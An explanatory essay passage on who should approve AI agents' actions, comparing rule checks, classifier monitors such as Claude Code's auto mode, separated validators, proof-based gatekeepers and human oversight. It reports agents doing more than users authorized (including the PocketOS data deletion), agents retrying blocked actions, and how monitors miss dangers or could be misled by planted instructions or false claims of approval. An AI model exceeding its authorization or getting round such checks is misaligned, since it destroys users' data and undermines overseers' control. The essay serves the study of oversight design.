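In Yan's experiment, a model flagged every unrequested action for review, and people still approved almost half of them. A person at the gate doesn't guarantee safety, but the alternatives also have weaknesses, so the table compares five possible holders. Its last column lists the people and companies who would be responsible for mistakes made by software, which can't be held responsible itself.

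| Holder | What it can see | How it fails | Speed | Who answers for its errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner itself | The agent's whole record of the task | Repeats the misunderstanding behind the action | No extra delay | Whoever deployed the agent, and its developer |
| Fixed rules and credentials | The command, its target and the account it uses | Miss dangers that nobody wrote a rule for | Almost instant | Whoever wrote the rules or issued the credentials |
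| A second model | Whatever its designers pass to it | Misjudges the danger or what the user allowed | Usually seconds | The company that supplies it and the one that relies on it |
| A formal verifier | The action, a world model and a written definition of safety | Proves the wrong thing if the model or definition is incomplete | Quick to check a proof, often slow to find one | Whoever approved the model and the definition |
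| A person | The approval screen, plus what they know about the work | Tires, hurries or trusts a misleading summary | Seconds to hours | The person and their employer |

An agent, a person and a piece of software can share the blame for the same action. At PocketOS, the agent proposed the deletion, the founder had created the token, and the hosting company's software accepted the request without a delay.

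The planner has the most information, but the mistake that led it to propose an action can also distort its review of that action. Outside advice doesn't always help. One agent that Zhao and colleagues tested was about to file a dispute in an appeal to restore a video when it asked for a forecast, which predicted no risk. The forecast didn't cover the procedural conditions for filing, but the agent took it as confirmation that it had met them all and filed the dispute unchanged.

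An agent can't argue with a fixed rule, but rules have a mathematical limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no program can block every dangerous program and allow every harmless one. Suppose a script runs a long calculation and deletes the customer table if the calculation ever finishes. To judge the script, a guardrail has to determine whether the calculation will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. The paper also proves that a finite blacklist always misses some dangerous programs, because there are infinitely many. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) describes a similar limit for rules that approve programs.

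Despite these results, a guardrail can block everything dangerous if it also blocks some harmless programs. The proof also assumes that some programs can do the damage and others can't. A credential without permission to delete tables makes that assumption false. No script that relies on it can delete a table, so nobody has to predict what the script will do.

### When two checks share their mistakes

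An obvious remedy for an unreliable check is to add another. If one check misses 10% of dangerous actions and a second misses 17%, the two together could miss as few as 1.7%, but only if their mistakes are unrelated. In general,

combined miss rate = share the first check misses × share of those that the second also misses

Out of 1,000 dangerous actions, 100 get past the first check. What happens next depends on how the mistakes overlap:

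| Overlap | Dangerous actions that pass both checks | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 17 | 1.7% |
| The second check catches half of what the first missed | 50 | 5% |
| Everything the first check misses also escapes the second | 100 | 10% |

In the last case, the second check adds nothing, because the first check already catches every dangerous action that the second one does. The second check would still look useful if tested alone, since it catches 83% of dangerous actions. It can also make things worse by adding false alarms. If either check can block an action and each wrongly blocks a different 5% of harmless actions, together they wrongly block 10% of them.

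*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) includes the same condition in a standard rule from safety engineering. If two redundant parts fail independently, each at most once in n uses, they fail together at most once in n² uses. Real checks often don't fail independently, as in the study of 1,053 testers, who caught very few of the commands that the automated check missed.

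Two checks are likely to share mistakes if they use the same model or lack the same fact. Three different models could all approve the PocketOS deletion if each saw only a request to delete a staging volume and none could look up what the volume held. A person who relies only on the agent's summary could miss the same fact. A credential limited to staging would still have blocked the request, because it doesn't depend on anyone understanding the situation.

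### Claude Code's auto mode

The automated check in Claude Code, called auto mode, combines three of the five holders. It has fixed rules in front, a second model in the middle and a person as the last resort. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

- **Tier 1** allows built-in tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and anything that matches a narrow rule the user has set. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program.
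- **Tier 2** allows edits to files inside the project, because users can review them with version control, software that keeps a history of changes.
- **Tier 3** sends everything else to a classifier, including most commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, the second reviews the same material and reasons through the decision. Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it.

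Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on two sets of dangerous actions. One set contained 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but did more than the user had authorized. The other contained 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
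| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it can't catch dangerous actions that the first stage missed. It cuts false alarms from 85 per 1,000 harmless actions to four, but it also lets more than twice as many dangerous actions through. Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but calls the change "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action.

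The 17% is about nine misses in only 52 examples, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The examples also came from cases where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In outside tests, *Measuring the Permission Gate* found a significantly higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous requests, while tests that Anthropic commissioned found a 7% miss rate on artificial attacks after improvements to the classifier.

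In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had authorized. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier might mistake that for permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

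### What the classifier doesn't see

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because the agent could mislead it by claiming, for instance, that the user had already approved the action. It doesn't receive the results of the agent's tools either, because an attacker might have planted instructions in a web page or file. A separate scan looks for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

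This design keeps some of the planner's mistakes from spreading to the check, but it also hides useful facts. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it. It could also read the database address in a command like the one in July without knowing that the address belonged to a live system.

Anthropic tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. When it also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on the overeager actions. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangers but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic has since given it some facts directly, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

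Cursor, the coding tool involved in the PocketOS deletion, now has a classifier that can open files before deciding whether to block an action. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it does this because a command to run a script may be safe or unsafe depending on what the script contains. Opening files gives the classifier more information but also exposes it to any misleading text in them. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and interrupts about 7% of conversations at least once. Gomes and McPeak don't give a miss rate, so we can't tell from these figures whether it is a better gate than Anthropic's.

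### When the gate returns to a person

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code's agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without getting around the block. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If no one is available to ask, the program ends instead.

These limits should rarely interrupt an agent that is behaving well. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce 20 blocks. The limits are less reassuring if the agent keeps attempting something dangerous. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because similar attempts will often get the same verdict, but the gate still needs a low miss rate even with a limit on retries.

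The classifier cannot approve actions that Anthropic categorizes as "hard denies", which include sending code or secrets to outsiders. To take such an action, a user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though it has made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. In late October 2026 it began extending the default to most of its other apps.

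### Separating thinking from acting

A gate is of little use if the agent can bypass it. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) argues that safety instructions in a prompt have this weakness, because an attacker may have taken over the model that reads them. The paper proposes splitting an agent into two programs. One contains the language model and can only propose actions, because it has no access to files, the network or the command line. The other carries out actions but contains no planner. A validator sits between them, out of the agent's reach.

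The idea comes from computer security. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, handles incoming connections in a process with few powers and leaves sensitive operations to a separate process. An attacker who takes over the exposed process doesn't automatically gain the other's powers.

Fokou's validator has four tiers, and a proposed action moves to a later tier only if the earlier ones can't settle it:

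| What decides | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules about the type of action and its target | Under 1 millisecond |
| Known danger patterns and a small trained classifier | 1.9 seconds |
| A separate language model, limited to 100 calls a day by default | 2.1 seconds |
| A person | Up to 5 minutes, after which the action is refused |

The small classifier should need only a fraction of a second, and Fokou attributes the delay to the software that runs it. If any tier fails, the validator blocks the action. The system also labels sensitive data so the validator can detect when the agent tries to send it elsewhere. It saves a copy of a file before overwriting or deleting it.

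To test the validator, Fokou fed it 280 harmful actions directly, as if an attacker fully controlled the agent. He did this because the three main models he tried refused to propose any of the harmful actions, with or without the validator. In its default configuration, the validator blocked 277 of the 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate actions. A stricter configuration blocked every attack but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions.

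These results are probably too favourable. Early tests revealed gaps in the rules, such as missing protection for password files, and Fokou closed them before measuring the final scores. New attacks could exploit other gaps. The tests also included only fifty legitimate actions, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

Separation ensures that the check runs, but the check can still reach the wrong verdict. All three attacks that succeeded got past the language model, which receives only the action and its contents and so can't always determine whether an ambiguous action fits the task. Fokou also acknowledges that the validator doesn't inspect the contents of a script before it runs, and that the design fails if someone compromises the program that carries out the actions. Separation would have helped at PocketOS only if the validator had flagged the request as dangerous,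 or if the program holding the credentials had lacked access to the live volume.

### A gatekeeper that demands proof

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a much stricter gate. In what they call Guaranteed Safe AI, nothing that an AI system produces takes effect until a verifier approves it. This requires three things:

- a world model that describes how the system's actions affect the outside world
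- a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable
- a verifier that proves the specification holds in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't

For the customer migration, the specification might require that every program keep access to the data it needs. The world model would describe the database and every program that uses it. The agent would have to supply a migration and a proof that the migration breaks none of those programs. Finding such a proof can be very hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check one. People therefore have to trust the checker, the specification and the world model, but they don't have to understand or trust the agent.

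The paper ranks verifiers from 0 to 10. Ordinary testing is near the bottom, and proofs short enough for people to follow are at the top. Only the top three levels provide strong guarantees. They require at least a measure of how much the verifier has left unchecked.

The proof applies to the world model, not the world. If the description of the database omitted the old billing program, the verifier could correctly prove that a migration was safe and the company would still lose its billing. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such errors. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

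(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a model has an error rate of 0.1% per step, the chance of no errors is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. A proof about a long plan is therefore useful only if the model is very accurate.

Critics object that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. A model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee is weaker where knowledge is poor. An AI system that could carry out complicated and dangerous plans would show that the world is predictable enough to model. And every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, but a written model at least lets people inspect them.

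The last reply is the strongest, because someone could notice that the billing program was missing from a written list. The reply about dangerous AI is weaker, because a system might predict the world well enough to cause harm without giving people a model they can read and check. Including uncertainty is good practice, but it helps only if someone has realized what might be missing.

The approach is most convincing where people can describe the relevant part of the world almost completely. The paper's examples include translating code from one programming language to another and screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences. The paper also recommends monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is wrong, and having a simpler backup system ready to take over.

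### Letting a cautious theory veto

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how a gate could work even when no one knows which theory of the world is right. The gate tracks many theories and uses Bayes' rule to update how plausible each one is as data arrives. It blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too high a chance of harm.

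Suppose there are three theories about what will happen when the migration deletes the old name column:

| Theory | Plausibility | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| No other program uses the column | 70% | 1% |
| A reporting program uses it but can manage without it | 25% | 2% |
| The billing program needs it | 5% | 90% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by plausibility, is 5.7%, so a gate that allows up to 10% would let the migration run. A more cautious gate would instead use the highest estimate of harm from any sufficiently plausible theory. It ranks the theories from most to least plausible and keeps each one whose plausibility is at least a fraction α of the running total. If α is 0.04, the gate keeps the billing theory, because 5% is more than 4% of the total. The estimated risk is then 90%, and the gate blocks the migration. If α is 0.1, the gate drops the billing theory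 and the estimate falls to 2%, which makes this gate less cautious than one that uses the average.

The main result says how small α has to be. Let p be the plausibility of the true theory before any data arrives, and δ the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If α < δp, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory the gate keeps

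This holds for every action at every time, even if the agent's behaviour affects what data it collects. In practice, nobody knows p, the true theory's initial plausibility. If it were 5% and the company wanted 90% confidence, α would have to be below 0.005. A theory with only 0.5% support could then block an action, so the gate would probably block a lot of harmless work.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a game where an agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown payoffs. If a payoff exceeded a limit, an explosion ended the game. The gate blocked almost everything when α was close to 0 and little when α was close to 1, where explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a gate that used the average, so the experiment doesn't show a clear practical advantage for this kind of caution.

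The game also shows that keeping the risk of each action small isn't enough over a long run. Even a gate that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted a 10% risk at each turn. Over 25 turns, that risk gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

This method can work with a less trustworthy world model than a single proof can, since only one of its theories has to be true. But if no theory on the list includes the billing program, even the worst prediction will be reassuring. Bengio and colleagues suggest that partial theories might be enough, such as a short account of one way an action could go wrong. They leave this as an open problem, along with how to compute the plausibilities and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the estimate.

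### Where the gatekeeper programmes stand

The gatekeeper idea became the basis of a British government research programme, which Dalrymple led at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced a plan to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other agents within agreed limits in areas such as electricity grids and clinical trials.

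The programme has since changed direction. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ARIA stopped looking for a team to develop specialized AI for the gatekeeper because general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's current director, Ammann, writes that £18 million intended for that work has gone to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027.

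ARIA changed its plans because of the pace of AI progress and the lack of political agreement, not because a gatekeeper had failed, so none of this shows that gatekeepers can't work. But the programme no longer aims to make gatekeepers the standard way to deploy powerful AI.

In July 2026 LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio continues his research, published a safety case for a "Scientist AI", a predictor that could serve as a guardrail for other systems. Such a gate has to be honest, since a predictor with its own goals could approve harmful actions that served them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) therefore propose never rewarding the predictor for the consequences of its answers. They also want its training data to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain human goals without adopting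 them.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in its training would reward that. The paper says this is not an absolute guarantee. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agents that contain the predictor. A predictor that missed a danger because it had never learned of the billing program would be making an honest mistake. The paper also specifies what the labelling of training data must achieve but doesn't give a finished method for it. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the paper's assumptions.

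### What human authority requires

Even with a perfect verifier, people would have to decide what counts as safe. Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally set the acceptable level of risk. Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, people will need to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions behind them. Another argument for human authority is that people can change the goal, use knowledge that no one has given to the software, and take responsibility for the result.

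A developer could try to train a model to respect that authority, for example to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around a rule. If a permission check blocked the customer migration, such a model would leave the migration undone. But training affects only what a model tries to do, so a separate gate would still have to stop a model that didn't comply.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, override outputs and stop the systems. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, but two people must normally confirm a match when a system identifies someone from biometric data.

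The power to stop a system is useful only if there is time to use it. At PocketOS, a stop button would have been too slow, but a built-in delay would have worked. Human authority over fast agents therefore depends on what people decide beforehand about credentials, delays and which actions need approval.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. An agent that reorganizes a company's customer table would probably not fall into either high-risk category, so the company would have to decide for itself who holds the gate.
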